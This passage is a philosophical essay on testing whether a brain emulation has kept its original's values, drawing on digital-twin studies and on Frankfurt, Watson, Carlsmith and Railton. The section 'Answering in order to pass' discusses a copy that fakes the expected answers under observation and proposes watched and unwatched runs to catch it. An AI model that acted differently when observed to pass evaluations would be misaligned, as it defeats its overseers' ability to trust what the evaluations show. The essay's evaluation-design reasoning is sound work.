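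Other recent results are more encouraging. In a later version of their study, run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Park and colleagues built imitations from both interviews and survey answers. These agreed with the person 73 per cent of the time and with an uninformed model 64 per cent of the time, so they captured something specific to that person. The people agreed with themselves 80 per cent of the time.

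The extra information didn't help with games played for money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. The average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly worse than the 0.28 from assuming that everyone behaves like the average participant. When participants repeated the games, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how those values turn into behaviour under different incentives. This matters to the board because it is hiring the copy to handle money.

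An imitation may still fool people who know the original. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) cites a study in which language models imitating particular people fooled those people's acquaintances 48.3 per cent of the time. So a personalised Turing test, which Sandberg and Bostrom use to illustrate one of their higher levels of success in emulation, seems a weak test of whether a copy has kept someone's values.

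### Why twins are weak evidence about emulations

An emulation would start from the brain itself, while a twin, like the model trained on a diary, has only what a person happened to tell somebody. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every twin "by design a lossy representation" of its subject. The evidence from twins and the diary model therefore doesn't show that emulations will make poor copies.

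The twins' successes don't carry over to emulations either. A language model can give Mara's answer because it has read a great deal by people like her, but that has no bearing on whether a team has reconstructed her synapses correctly. An emulation is also likely to go wrong in different ways. A twin drifts towards a typical respondent's answer, whereas a faulty emulation might lose a memory or react with abnormal fear. The errors could be similar if technicians can't measure some property of Mara's neurons and fill in the population average, because her copy may then also be pulled towards the average person.

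The methods transfer better than the results. A team testing Mara's copy should compare how often it agrees with her to how often some simple alternatives do, including the majority answer. If an emulation of her deputy agreed with her just as often, the copy's agreement would be little evidence that it had kept anything particular to Mara.

Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, responded to the confusion over Eon Systems' fruit fly with *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. It calls for a scientific discussion of success criteria and validation metrics.

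### Batteries of tests

*Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) offers the fullest proposal for such metrics. Linssen and Koene assume for the sake of argument that emulation will work. Builders will then face many decisions in which accuracy costs money, such as how many compartments to use for each neuron and how finely to divide time. Halving the time step typically doubles the computing required, but too long a step can make neurons fire together when they shouldn't. They see no way to tell in advance which settings are adequate, so they propose testing them.

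Some of their tests compare patterns of neural activity. Others are standard psychological tests of memory, planning, language, movement and social understanding. In the Stroop test, for example, a person sees the word "red" printed in green ink and has to name the colour of the ink. They would also test personal memories and professional expertise. They define fidelity by how closely the emulation's profile of scores matches the original's, rather than by how high the scores are. If the original was dyslexic, they expect the emulation to be dyslexic too.

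They admit that no battery of tests has been agreed on, and that nobody knows which tests are essential or which scores are good enough. They conclude that a comprehensive battery is "necessary, but not sufficient" for assessing fidelity.

That seems right about fidelity in general, but it fits values less well, because most of the tests they describe measure abilities. A copy of Mara could do badly on the Stroop test and still care about patients exactly as she did, so passing the whole battery isn't necessary for keeping her values. It is even further from sufficient, since an embezzler and an honest accountant might have nearly identical profiles on memory, planning and mental arithmetic. Linssen and Koene do mention tests of prosocial behaviour, but a board would need many more of those, set in the kinds of situation that its administrator will face.

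They expect that personality, desires and goals could shift simply because the person has left a biological body, so they suggest giving the first battery of tests directly after the upload, to pick up errors in the copying rather than the effects of a new life. This would give Mara's board a sensible baseline, but it wouldn't measure any shift that came later, when the copy would be running the budget.

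Linssen and Koene also expect builders to make their models as faithful as their resources allow. But if a team keeps adjusting Mara's copy until its answers match hers on a fixed list of questions, good results on that list are no longer independent evidence that the copy is good. The board should therefore withhold some of Mara's answers from the team.

### Same choices, different goals

Suppose the board somehow knew from the tests that the copy's choices matched Mara's throughout S. The copy might still not have her values. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that behaviour results from a goal together with a way of choosing, and that many different pairs of goal and way of choosing can produce the same behaviour.

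In the simplest version, let R be a goal and p a way of choosing, meaning a rule that turns any goal into a pattern of choices. Suppose R and p together produce Mara's pattern of choices, π, so that p(R) = π. Define another rule, p*, that turns each goal into the choices p would produce from the opposite goal, so that p*(R) = p(−R), where −R is the opposite of R. Then p*(−R) = p(R) = π.

Mara tells the board the truth. She may want it to be well informed and act sensibly on that wish. She may instead want to deceive the board, but always do the opposite of what would achieve her aims. Or she may want nothing at all and tell the truth by reflex. All three explanations predict the same behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the strange ones can be about as simple as the sensible one.

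A defender of the same-choices standard can reply that the difference has no effect. If the copy would choose as Mara would in every possible situation, the perverse deceiver will never deceive anyone, so its goal can't harm the board. One might also doubt that a creature wants something it would thwart in every possible situation.

This is a good reply, but it relies on "every possible situation". The board can test only a finite list of situations. Many more pairs fit the evidence from that list, and some of them predict different behaviour in situations outside it. For example, a copy that cares about being trusted might give the same answers as a copy that cares about honesty until a lie would be completely safe.

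The reply also depends on nobody changing the copy. Suppose engineers later improve its reasoning, which repairs the perverse way of choosing but leaves the goal alone. Mara's honest copy would become better at keeping the board informed, while the perverse one would start to deceive it, even though the two had made the same choices in every situation before the repair. A board that never intends to upgrade its copy can ignore this, but many people want emulations partly because engineers could speed them up and enhance them.

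The objection is weaker against emulation than against attempts to infer someone's values from their behaviour. The designer of an AI system who studies Mara's record has to decide which parts reflect her goals and which reflect her mistakes, but a team that copies her brain does not. If the copy works by the same internal process, it has whatever goals and way of choosing Mara has. Matching choices, though, are only indirect evidence that the process is the same. Zhang and Ma raise a related worry about language models, which may give answers like a person's while representing the concepts quite differently.

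### Lapses the original disowns

Another objection is that the standard can be too strict, because Mara sometimes does things she doesn't want to do. When she is tired, she approves about one request in twenty without reading it, and she is ashamed of this. A copy that matched her choices would have to do the same. A copy that always read the request would be at a distance of up to 0.05 from her in those situations, so with a tolerance of 0.01 it could fail the standard because it was more careful than she was.

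This problem has already come up in studies of digital twins. Toubia and colleagues noticed that their twins often gave the textbook answer where people made a familiar mistake, and asked whether researchers should regard twins as "improved" humans. Such a twin is useless for studying human error, though someone hiring an administrator might be pleased with it.

The distance measure can't distinguish these cases, because it counts the loss of a vice the same as the loss of a virtue. If the board counted only the changes that make bad outcomes more likely, it would be judging the copy by its own opinion of good administration rather than by whether the copy had kept Mara's values. To judge that, the board would have to know which of her choices she endorses, which depends on what she would accept on reflection.

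Even a welcome difference is worth investigating. Mara's carelessness when tired may come from the same sympathy that makes her stay late with anxious families. If the copy never gets careless, it may just no longer get tired, or it may have lost some of that sympathy and stopped staying late.

### Answering in order to pass

A copy could also give Mara's answers because it wants to pass. It would have her memories, including those of agreeing to the scan and probably of taking the tests beforehand. So it would know what the board hoped to see, and would be better than almost anyone else at working out what she would have answered. If it no longer minded deceiving people, it could still answer every question about honesty exactly as she did.

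Strictly, this doesn't refute the standard, because if S includes both tests and unobserved situations, a copy that behaves like Mara only under observation fails. But the board has to rely on the tests, which mostly cover the situations in S where the copy is observed.

Linssen and Koene note that test-takers may fake good or bad results, and that test designers can build in checks for exaggeration and inconsistency. These checks catch people who invent a character as they go along, but would probably miss an emulation that only has to remember what the original person was like.

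Mara's own answers may also be unreliable. People like to look good, so if asked in advance whether she would report the insurer's overpayment, she would probably say yes whether or not it was true. A copy that also said yes would match her claim about herself, but not necessarily what she would do. Peng and colleagues found that people's answers correlated less with their twins' answers on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable, and that the twins seemed to lean towards the acceptable one. Tests based on stated answers are therefore weakest on the subjects where a board would most want the truth.

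Records of what Mara did with real money would be a better basis for comparison. Technicians could also start two runs of the copy from the same saved state and tell one that the board was watching and the other that it wasn't. A difference between the runs would be informative, provided the copy believed what it was told and Mara herself would have behaved the same way in both cases. This test would involve the kind of deception that Bradley and Saad object to.

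A copy caught adjusting its answers would not necessarily have lost Mara's values. If it thinks it will be deleted for failing, it has a strong reason to give safe answers. Mara had no such reason when she took the same tests before the scan, and she might have adjusted her answers too if she had been in the copy's position.

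## Must the emulation endorse the same values on reflection?

When two departments make equally good requests and an old friend runs one of them, Mara usually funds the friend's. Under the same-choices standard, her copy must have this habit too. But Mara dislikes the habit and would stop if she could, so many philosophers would say it isn't one of her values. On their view, a person's values are the wants she endorses, which may be only some of the wants that move her. A board that accepted this view would ask whether Mara and her copy would endorse the same things after careful thought, even if neither always lived up to them.

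### Wants that a person stands behind

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of this idea in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Pomona College course notes summarise his definitions. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as fund a friend's ward. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. Frankfurt cares most about second-order volitions, in which someone wants a certain first-order desire to be the one that moves her to act. His example of a second-order desire without a second-order volition is a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand it, but doesn't want it to make him take the drug.

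Mara wants her desire to be fair to win, which is what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. He compares two addicts who both crave a drug and both take it. One wants the craving to lose, and can say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no view about which of his desires should win. Mara's copy could be like the wanton, favouring her friends as often as she does but not minding. On Frankfurt's account, the copy would have lost something important about her. The loss might also show up in its choices if the board looked widely enough. For example, Mara asks her deputy to check any decision that involves a friend, and a copy that didn't mind its favouritism might not ask.

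Gary Watson thought Frankfurt had picked out the wrong feature. In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) points out that second-order volitions are only desires, so adding them to a conflict just increases the number of competing desires. A person might not care which of her second-order desires wins, and moving up to a third order raises the same problem. Frankfurt had replied that someone can stop the series by committing herself decisively to one desire, but Watson finds this arbitrary unless something explains why that commitment represents her. According to Scanlon, Frankfurt later put more weight on whether a person identifies wholeheartedly with some of her higher-order attitudes rather than others.

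Watson separates valuing from desiring. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet without seeing anything good in it, not even a small benefit that other considerations outweigh. Watson identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that she, when calm and not deceiving herself, "articulates as definitive of the good, fulfilling, and defensible life". He adds that people usually first ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, and only later, if at all, which of their desires they want to act on.

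This also excludes some attitudes that sound like values. Someone may feel guilty at the thought of divorce because of her upbringing, even though she sees no reason to stay married. For Watson, the guilt doesn't show that she values staying married. A copy could therefore lose some of Mara's guilt and keep all her values, although a board that saw only her discomfort might find it hard to tell which guilt reflected her values.

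David Lewis kept Frankfurt's idea that the key attitude is a desire about desires. In Lewis (2009), *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, he took valuing something to be desiring to desire it, and he counted something as a value exactly when we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. Mara's board only wants to know about Mara, so it can easily say who "we" are. The ideal conditions are much harder to specify. Lewis's answer is roughly that we should imagine the thing as fully and vividly as possible, which leaves a lot for a test designer to decide.

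All three philosophers would probably agree that favouring friends isn't one of Mara's values, but other people might disagree, at least in a slightly different case. The Experimental Philosophy Blog describes research finding that when someone rejects one of her own desires, people tend to see it as part of her true self if it is a desire to do something good, but not if it is a desire to do something bad. Suppose Mara had come to believe that all personal loyalty is corrupt, and wished she didn't want to visit a dying friend. Many observers would say that her affection was part of her true self. Their own view of what is good would influence their view of what she values, so it would be risky to let the board decide which of her wants count. The reflective endorsement standard leaves that decision to Mara and her copy.

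### Putting both through the same reflection

To apply the standard, a team puts Mara and her copy separately through the same reflection procedure, then compares which values each accepts. The two mustn't confer, because one might persuade the other.

Reflection can turn out differently on different occasions, even for the same person, so it helps to use probabilities again. Let r be the procedure, with all its details fixed, and v a possible value, such as treating friends and strangers alike. Mara accepts v after r with probability M(v | r), and the copy with probability C(v | r). The copy meets the standard for that procedure if the difference between them is small for every value on the list:

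|M(v | r) − C(v | r)| ≤ ε

At least four things have to be fixed before r means anything definite.

- Information: whether they see only the hospital's accounts, for example, or also meet patients who lost a service because of a decision.
- Time: an afternoon, a year, or as long as they want.
- Order of arguments: whether they hear the case for loyalty before or after the case for fairness.
- Company: whether they think alone, with critics, or with the friends whose requests are at issue.

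Watson notes that some desires influence a person's judgement only while she has them, which is a good reason to worry about when she is asked for her values and who is with her. While an old friend sits across the desk, Mara may sincerely believe that his ward deserves the money, then regret that judgement the next day. If we asked for her verdict during the meeting, we would record a value that she rejects for the rest of the week.

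The settings can even change the verdict on the same pair. Suppose Mara is considering whether loyalty to old colleagues should ever affect how she divides the money. She gives the case for fairness a strength of 3 and the case for loyalty a strength of 2, whichever she hears first. The copy assigns the same strengths, but a small fault in the model makes it give only half weight to the case it hears second, unless it has time to go over both again.

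| Procedure | Mara, fairness against loyalty | Copy, fairness against loyalty | Same conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness argued first | 3 to 2 | 3 to 1 | Yes |
| Loyalty argued first | 3 to 2 | 1.5 to 2 | No |
| Loyalty argued first, with time to review | 3 to 2 | 3 to 2 | Yes |

The copy passes or fails depending on who speaks first and whether anyone is in a hurry. The procedure with time to review seems to give the right answer here, but only because the example stipulates that the fault is in the copy's reasoning and not its values. A team that saw only the two conclusions couldn't tell a fault in reasoning from a change of values. It could also pass a copy whose values differ from Mara's. If the copy would accept lying to the board in an emergency and Mara wouldn't, a procedure that never mentions emergencies won't reveal the difference.

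The scan also makes the comparison difficult in practice. If Mara reflects before it, the scan records someone who has already been through the procedure and remembers her conclusions. If she waits and the scan destroys her brain, she never reflects. A fair comparison needs a scan that leaves her alive, so that she and the copy can start from nearly the same state. With today's methods, the board would have to use her record and whatever she said beforehand to guess what she would have concluded.

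Even if Mara is alive, she can go through the procedure only once without remembering an earlier attempt. Technicians could restore the copy to its starting state and run it a hundred times. If it accepted a value in 60 of those runs, Mara's single verdict would be weak evidence about whether the copy was faithful, because the team would expect a faithful copy's original to have only about a 60 per cent chance of accepting the value. If the copy accepted the value in 99 runs and Mara rejected it, something would probably be wrong. So the comparison is most informative for values on which the copy reaches the same verdict in nearly every run.

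### Does reflection settle on one answer?

The settings would matter much less if every sensible procedure led Mara to the same values. A team could then choose any of these procedures, as long as it gave her and the copy enough time.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) doubts that anyone can count on this. He discusses the theory that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of her would value. He finds the theory attractive and has treated it as his best guess, but he has difficulty saying which idealized version it should use. If people's goals were stored separately in their heads, an engineer could improve their knowledge and intelligence without changing the goals. But human beliefs, habits and desires are mixed together, so the procedure used to idealize a person partly determines what counts as her values.

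One of Carlsmith's examples is a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. A committed altruist learns that it would make her an egoist too. If she reads it, she will think it has shown her a better way to live, but if she doesn't, she will think of it as a kind of brainwashing. Carlsmith sees no neutral fact that settles whether her ideal procedure includes reading the book.

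He considers three ways to choose a procedure, and each has a counterpart for Mara's board.

The board could pick one without asking Mara, for instance by requiring that she know every relevant fact. This would correct some plain mistakes. If Mara funds a friend's clinic because she thinks it treats more patients than it does, better figures will change her mind. But facts alone don't determine how much loyalty should count against fairness. Knowing everything would also require a mind vastly larger than a human one. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light that the ordinary Carlsmith can't understand. He doesn't know whether this being has seen something precious or has simply become an alien.

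Mara could instead choose the procedure herself. This respects her judgement, but she may be undecided about both how to reflect and what to value. She may also choose badly, for example by picking a procedure that stops her from ever learning an unwelcome fact.

The board could instead use whatever procedure Mara would choose after reflecting. But it would need a second procedure to find out what she would choose, a third to choose the second, and so on. Requiring that people approve of a procedure after going through it won't help much, because a person brainwashed into loving paperclips might well be grateful for the brainwashing.

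These problems are more serious for Carlsmith's theory than for the board, because he needs a procedure whose results make something valuable, while the board only needs to compare two minds fairly. The board could let Mara choose the settings before the scan, apply them to both her and the copy, and accept that other settings might have led both to other values. But if it tests the copy under only one group of settings, it can't claim that the copy shares her reflective values in general.

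Carlsmith also thinks that some disagreement among idealized selves is tolerable. Very few of the people he might become would want to spend their lives eating bricks, even if they disagreed about much else. The board could therefore focus on values that survive many different procedures. If Mara's copy accepts honesty towards the board whatever order it hears the arguments in and whoever it is with, the board learns more than it would from a single good result. If the copy accepts impartiality between friends and strangers only when it hears the fairness argument first, the board learns that the copy's view on impartiality is unsettled, and that Mara's may be too.

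Wei Dai and Wyeth also discussed whether a person's reflection converges. Wyeth suspects that there are no facts about the right way to turn vague wishes into definite preferences. If so, a person can only think about what she wants until she makes up her mind. Dai described a position on which each person's reflection still converges, so she can reasonably call the result her real values. Wyeth thought this was basically right, but he doubted that an individual's values always settle into a single equilibrium and guessed that the result depends on the environment.

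If Wyeth is right, even a perfect copy could reach different conclusions from Mara because it lives on a server and she lives in a town with a hospital. A team could give both the same papers and visitors, but probably not the same body or prospects. Wyeth also suspects that a person's values are about as complex as her mind, so nobody could work them out exactly without running the mind. If so, the team couldn't simply check the copy against a written list of Mara's considered values.

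Dai asked whether anyone should base an alignment plan on this kind of assumption, since philosophers disagree about it and seem unlikely to agree in time. The question is a good one for the board too, because a test that assumes convergence will mislead if there is none. Testing several settings takes more work, but it works whether or not values converge.

Too much convergence can make the test less useful, however. Suppose everyone who reflected for long enough ended up with the same values. Then a copy of Mara's deputy would pass when compared with Mara, and so would a copy of an embezzler. Passing would be good news about the values the copy would eventually reach, but it wouldn't show that the scan had preserved anything of Mara's, or that the embezzler's copy would be honest this year. The standard is most useful if Mara's reflection is fairly stable and other people's reflection leads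 them to different values.

Carlsmith concludes that reflecting on one's values is partly deciding who to be, and that no hypothetical self can make that decision for anyone. If so, Mara and a faithful copy might each face an open choice about loyalty and make it differently. The copy would then fail the standard even though nothing was lost in the scan.

### Order effects and choice blindness

Experiments give some idea of how stable people's moral reflection is over short periods. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) tested 324 professional philosophers, as well as other academics and non-academics. Participants judged pairs of hypothetical cases, and the experimenters varied the order. In one pair, someone can save five people from a runaway vehicle, in one case by flipping a switch that sends it towards another person and in the other by pushing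 a person into its path. People who considered the push first were more likely to judge the two actions alike.

The philosophers showed order effects about as large as everyone else's. The order also affected which general principles they later endorsed, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds roughly that it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect. This is more worrying for a reflection test than a shift in their view of one case, because reflection is supposed to produce principles.

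*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) tested whether more thought would reduce these order effects. Some participants had to wait before answering and were encouraged to consider other versions of the case and other ways to describe it. The effects were no smaller for them, or for philosophers who reported expertise on the issue or said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment. But a short pause in an online questionnaire is far less than a year of reflection, and these puzzles are famous partly because people feel torn about them. Mara may be similarly torn about loyalty to friends, but it is hard to believe that changing the order of an agenda could persuade her to embezzle.

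Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) raised a different doubt in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They gave 160 people a survey on a clipboard and asked how far they agreed with 12 moral statements, which were general principles for some people and current issues for others. When a participant turned the page, glue on the back of the clipboard pulled away a slip of paper and exposed a new set of statements underneath. Two of these meant the opposite of what the participant had read, but the ratings were unchanged. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email traffic might now appear to have agreed that it should be permitted to.

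The experimenters then asked the participants to read out some of their answers and explain them. 69 per cent accepted at least one of the two reversed statements, and 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view on at least one. Psychologists call this failure to notice the reversal "choice blindness". Some participants may have trusted the paper more than their memory, or not cared much about the issue. Even so, the reasons participants gave for the reversed answers can't have been the reasons for their original ones.

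Defending honesty fluently doesn't show that a copy values honesty. Remembering being Mara, or having just heard from an interviewer what Mara thought, might have led it to believe that it does. An interviewer should at least avoid telling the copy what Mara concluded. A bolder test would give the copy a false account of its own earlier answers and see whether it objects. Mara might well miss some of the changes too if she took the same test, so the interviewer should compare how often each of them objects.

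### Endorsing a value without acting on it

The copy could pass every test of this kind, under several settings and with sincere endorsements, and still run the hospital badly. Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio (1991) studied a patient known as EVR in *Preserved Access and Processing of Social Knowledge*. He had lost part of the lower middle region of his frontal lobes when surgeons removed a tumour. Before the operation he was a successful accountant with a family. Afterwards he drifted between jobs, put his savings into a business with a disreputable partner, went bankrupt and was twice divorced. He could spend hours deciding where to eat, though his scores on intelligence tests remained well above average.

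One possible explanation was that EVR no longer knew how people ought to behave, or could no longer reason about it. To test this, Saver and Damasio asked him to come up with ways of handling awkward social situations, foresee the consequences of actions, plan the steps towards a social goal, predict how people would act and resolve moral dilemmas. He did as well as the comparison participants or better, so the impairment that affected his life did not show up in these tests.

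EVR is only one patient, and reasoning well about a dilemma is not quite the same as endorsing a value. But a team testing Mara's copy would be asking similar questions under similar test conditions. The copy could argue convincingly that a hospital should treat patients before repainting its lobby, and still choose to spend the money on the lobby.

An emulation might be prone to this. Damasio proposes that emotional signals, many of them connected with the body, normally mark some options as good or bad before a person has finished reasoning about them, and that these signals no longer guided EVR's decisions. This explanation is disputed, but if it is roughly right, an emulation with a crude simulated body, or one that leaves out much of the brain's chemical signalling, might think clearly about what matters but lack what usually turns such thoughts into action.

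A defender of the reflective endorsement standard can reply that the standard is meant to identify the copy's values, and that self-control is a separate requirement. When a recovering alcoholic relapses, people usually say that he still values his sobriety but failed to protect it. Watson allows for this by distinguishing a person's valuational system, which produces her judgements about what to do, from her motivational system, which moves her to act. On Watson's view, someone acts freely to the extent that the two agree, and most people are free only in some respects.

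That reply works for occasional failures but is less convincing when the failure is complete. Watson himself holds that valuing something involves wanting it, and that if a supposed value never inclined someone to act in suitable circumstances, this would count against its being her value. A copy that praised honesty but never felt any pull towards it would probably not value honesty. No sharp line separates that copy from one that feels the pull but often gives in to a stronger desire, so a team would have to look at how a copy behaves even to decide what it values.

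The board would need to look at conduct anyway, because it wants to hand over a budget. It could give the copy a small budget first and check whether the copy did what it had said it would do. EVR's trouble was visible only over months of ordinary life, so a trial of one afternoon wouldn't be enough.

Self-control can also improve. If the copy still felt drawn to Mara's friends but managed to treat their requests like anybody else's, as she had been trying to do for years, it would make different choices from hers while accepting the same values.

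## Would the original's approval of the copy settle the matter?

Mara would probably be delighted with a copy that no longer favoured her friends, so the board might be able to settle the matter by asking her. Under the hypothetical approval standard, the copy passes if Mara, as she was at the scan and properly informed about the copy, would accept it as acting for her.

The board has to word its question carefully. If it asks Mara whether the copy has kept her values, she will answer as a witness. She will need some idea of what keeping a value involves, perhaps that the copy chooses as she does, and her answer could be wrong. Her approval is a separate standard only if her acceptance itself makes the copy close enough. Hospitals already recognize this kind of authority when they let a patient name her sister to make medical decisions for her without first checking that the sisters agree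 about everything.

### When Mara gives her verdict

Mara could approve before the scan by signing a consent form. No copy exists yet, so she is approving a plan and a technical team. Her signature matters a great deal to whether anyone may scan her, but it gives the board no evidence of how the scan turned out. The form would help more if it listed the kinds of error she would tolerate.

If she survives the scan, she can read a year of the copy's decisions and question it about them. The board could hardly get better evidence under this standard. But by then she is a year older than the person whose verdict the standard requires, and she may have spent that year watching the copy do her job. She might criticize it out of resentment, or praise it because she likes seeing herself in charge.

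If the scan kills her, she never judges the copy, and other people have to guess what she would have said. They may disagree, and each may assume she would have shared their own opinion. The board may do the same, especially if it has already paid for the scan.

The original could also approve of the copy's values without wanting anyone to run it. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22 people who work on preserving bodies or brains for possible revival. Sixteen at least leaned towards thinking that an ideal emulation would be a genuine revival, with continuous experience. McKenzie and colleagues warn that these respondents don't necessarily think emulation is desirable for themselves or good for society, and mention the danger that the system running a person's mind would be controlled by someone who didn't care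 about that person's interests. Anyone who thinks the emulation would really be them has more reason to worry about this.

Mara could likewise find nothing wrong with her copy's values and still want it switched off, because she doubts that the board will treat it decently. She could also dislike its values and want it to keep running, because nobody else at the hospital understands the accounts. If she only answered yes or no, the board wouldn't know whether she was judging the copy's values or saying whether it should keep running.

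### Ideal advisors

Philosophers have long used hypothetical approval to explain what is good for a person. People often want things that are bad for them because they don't know enough, so several philosophers have proposed that a person's good is what she would want for herself if she were fully informed. Rosati (1995) calls these theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts and names Sidgwick, Rawls, Brandt and Railton among their supporters. Loeb (1995) traces their appeal to the intuitions that what is good for someone should have some link to what motivates her, and that her motives seem to improve when she understands the facts.

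Peter Railton gave the most influential version in *Moral Realism* (1986). He imagines giving a person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, along with complete knowledge of his own psychology, history and circumstances. Railton calls the result A+, and asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were going to be in A's position. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard for him to digest. The informed Lonnie would want the ordinary Lonnie to want clear fluids.

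To apply Railton's theory to a copy, the board would have to imagine Mara+ and ask what kind of agent she would want acting for the ordinary Mara. But Railton designed the theory to describe what is good for a person, and Mara's values include things that are bad for her, such as giving up her evenings to sit with anxious families. An adviser who considered only Mara's own good might prefer a copy that didn't stay late. So the board should ask what Mara+ would want done in Mara's name, whether or not Mara would benefit.

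### Changing the judge by informing her

In *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, Robert Shope (1978) identified a mistake that can affect any standard of this kind. The mistake is to explain a fact by describing what would happen if a certain condition were met, while overlooking that meeting the condition could change that fact. Shope found it mainly in theories of knowledge, but also in Rawls's definition of "good".

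The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) illustrates this with Watson's squash player, whose temper gives him a good reason not to cross the court and shake his opponent's hand. A fully rational version of him would not have this temper, and so would have no reason to stay away. If a theory defines the player's reasons as whatever would motivate the rational version, it implies that the actual player has no reason to stay away either, even though he badly needs to.

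Mara's habit of consulting the ward nurses before every cut has the same structure. She consults them because she knows how little she sees from her office. A fully informed Mara would already know everything the nurses could tell her, so she wouldn't bother. If the board judged the copy by what the informed Mara would do, it would prefer a copy that had stopped consulting nurses.

Railton's wording avoids this trap because it asks what the informed person would want for the uninformed one. Mara+ would want an administrator with Mara's limited view to keep consulting. But *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a blog post about a philosophy class, describes a case that this wording doesn't handle. Suppose A's strongest desire is never to become less intelligent than he has been, and he would rather die than let that happen. A+ shares this desire. When A+ imagines being in A's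 condition, he imagines an enormous loss of intelligence, so he would want to die. Yet A himself has not become any less intelligent.

Something similar could happen if Mara had always said that a person whose mind was failing should hand over the budget. Mara+ has been made far cleverer than Mara, so a perfectly accurate copy of Mara looks to her like someone in severe decline, and she votes to remove it.

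According to the post, Liz Harman suggested ways around the problem. One is to fix what the desire refers to before idealizing anyone, so that "no less intelligent than I have been" means no less intelligent than A actually was. Another is to have A+ reason as if she were, and always had been, in A's condition. Either would work for Mara's copy, since the board only has to tell the judge that the baseline is Mara on the day of the scan.

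Careful wording doesn't help when the information changes the judge's values. Suppose the briefing includes the copy's notes from forty evenings on the children's ward, and Mara is so moved by them that she now puts children ahead of other patients. She then approves of the copy, which does the same. On the day of the scan, she would have called that priority unfair to the elderly. Under the standard, the verdict should come from Mara as she was then, but reading the notes has changed some of the values she judges by.

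The discussion under *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* shows how little agreement there is about such cases. According to the post, Railton allowed that learning a great deal might change someone's ultimate desires. The post objects that such a change might be a mere quirk. It argues that if people were built so that learning every fact about snails made them want to count blades of grass, that wouldn't make counting grass good for them. A commenter replied that perhaps it would, but that we have little reason to think human psychology is like that. The children's ward is a harder case than the snails, because caring more about sick children is an understandable response to meeting them.

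If Mara is alive, the board can at least detect the problem. It could ask her to divide imaginary budgets that have nothing to do with the copy, brief her, and then ask her again. If her answers have changed, her verdict on the copy has probably changed too. The board could also keep the briefing short and limit it to what the copy did and why. That would make her answers less likely to change, but she would also know less about the copy.

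### How much can one person appreciate?

So far we have assumed that the informed Mara is a single judge with a definite opinion. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is "unworkable", partly because there may be no such judge.

Suppose Mara+ has to compare life as a human administrator with life as an emulation that never sleeps and can talk to twenty departments at once. She could read reports about each life, but some experiences are hard to appreciate without having them. She could instead live each life in turn, but the first would change how she experienced the next. Sobel also considers a judge who forgets each life before beginning another and recovers all the memories at the end. It is far from clear that this judge would then have one settled point of view. Mara+ might also regard her ordinary self, Mara, with contempt, in which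 case she would presumably regard an accurate copy of Mara the same way.

Sobel's deeper worry, in a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, is that removing people's limits may remove part of what makes them value things as they do. Mara's sense of which meetings matter comes largely from never having time for all of them. A judge with unlimited time and attention might not understand why she ranked them at all.

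Rosati's objections start from the link between a person's good and what she cares about. Norlin (1995), in a review of her article, gives the example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. To grasp how much this hurts them, her ideal advisor must be able to empathize with them. But if the person lacks empathy herself, she may have no more reason to follow the advisor than someone who hates chocolate has to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-lover recommends it. Mara is known for her blunt emails. If the informed Mara felt the dismay they cause every department head, she might reject a blunt copy, and Mara might reasonably ask why that rejection should matter to her.

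Rosati also doubts that the ideal advisor is a coherent idea. Choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of resolute insensitivity, unlike choosing between ice creams, means choosing which sensibilities to develop. Someone who could fully appreciate both lives would need such a changeable character that she might not have enough personality left to prefer either.

Norlin thinks this does not prove that such an advisor is impossible. He also points out that these arguments apply only to theories that require full information, meaning everything there is to know about the options. They might not apply to a theory that required only what the person is capable of knowing.

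That reply suits the board well. The board needs only Mara's opinion on how one copy has handled one budget, not a comparison of every life open to an emulation, and she is already good at judging how other people handle budgets. The objections would become serious again if the board wanted her to approve of the copy's whole existence, or of what it might become over a thousand years.

### Welcome changes and unwelcome likenesses

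Even a reliable verdict from a stable, well-informed Mara might not show whether the copy had kept her values.

Mara is impatient. She thinks people who ramble in meetings are wasting patients' money, and she has never wished to be different. Her copy comes out of the scan more patient, and it cares about putting nervous people at ease as an end in itself. During its first year, two junior pharmacists tell it about mistakes they would have been afraid to mention to her. Mara reads the records, concludes that the copy is better at the job than she was, and gladly lets it act for her. But it has a value she never had, and she may still not want that value for herself.

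As a defender might point out, Mara probably approves because patience serves something she already valued, the safety of patients. That explains why her approval is sensible, but it doesn't make the copy's concern for nervous colleagues one of her values, any more than hiring a kind deputy would. She might also accept the deputy, or even a well-designed computer program, as acting for her, so a standard based on her approval measures whether she is willing to delegate.

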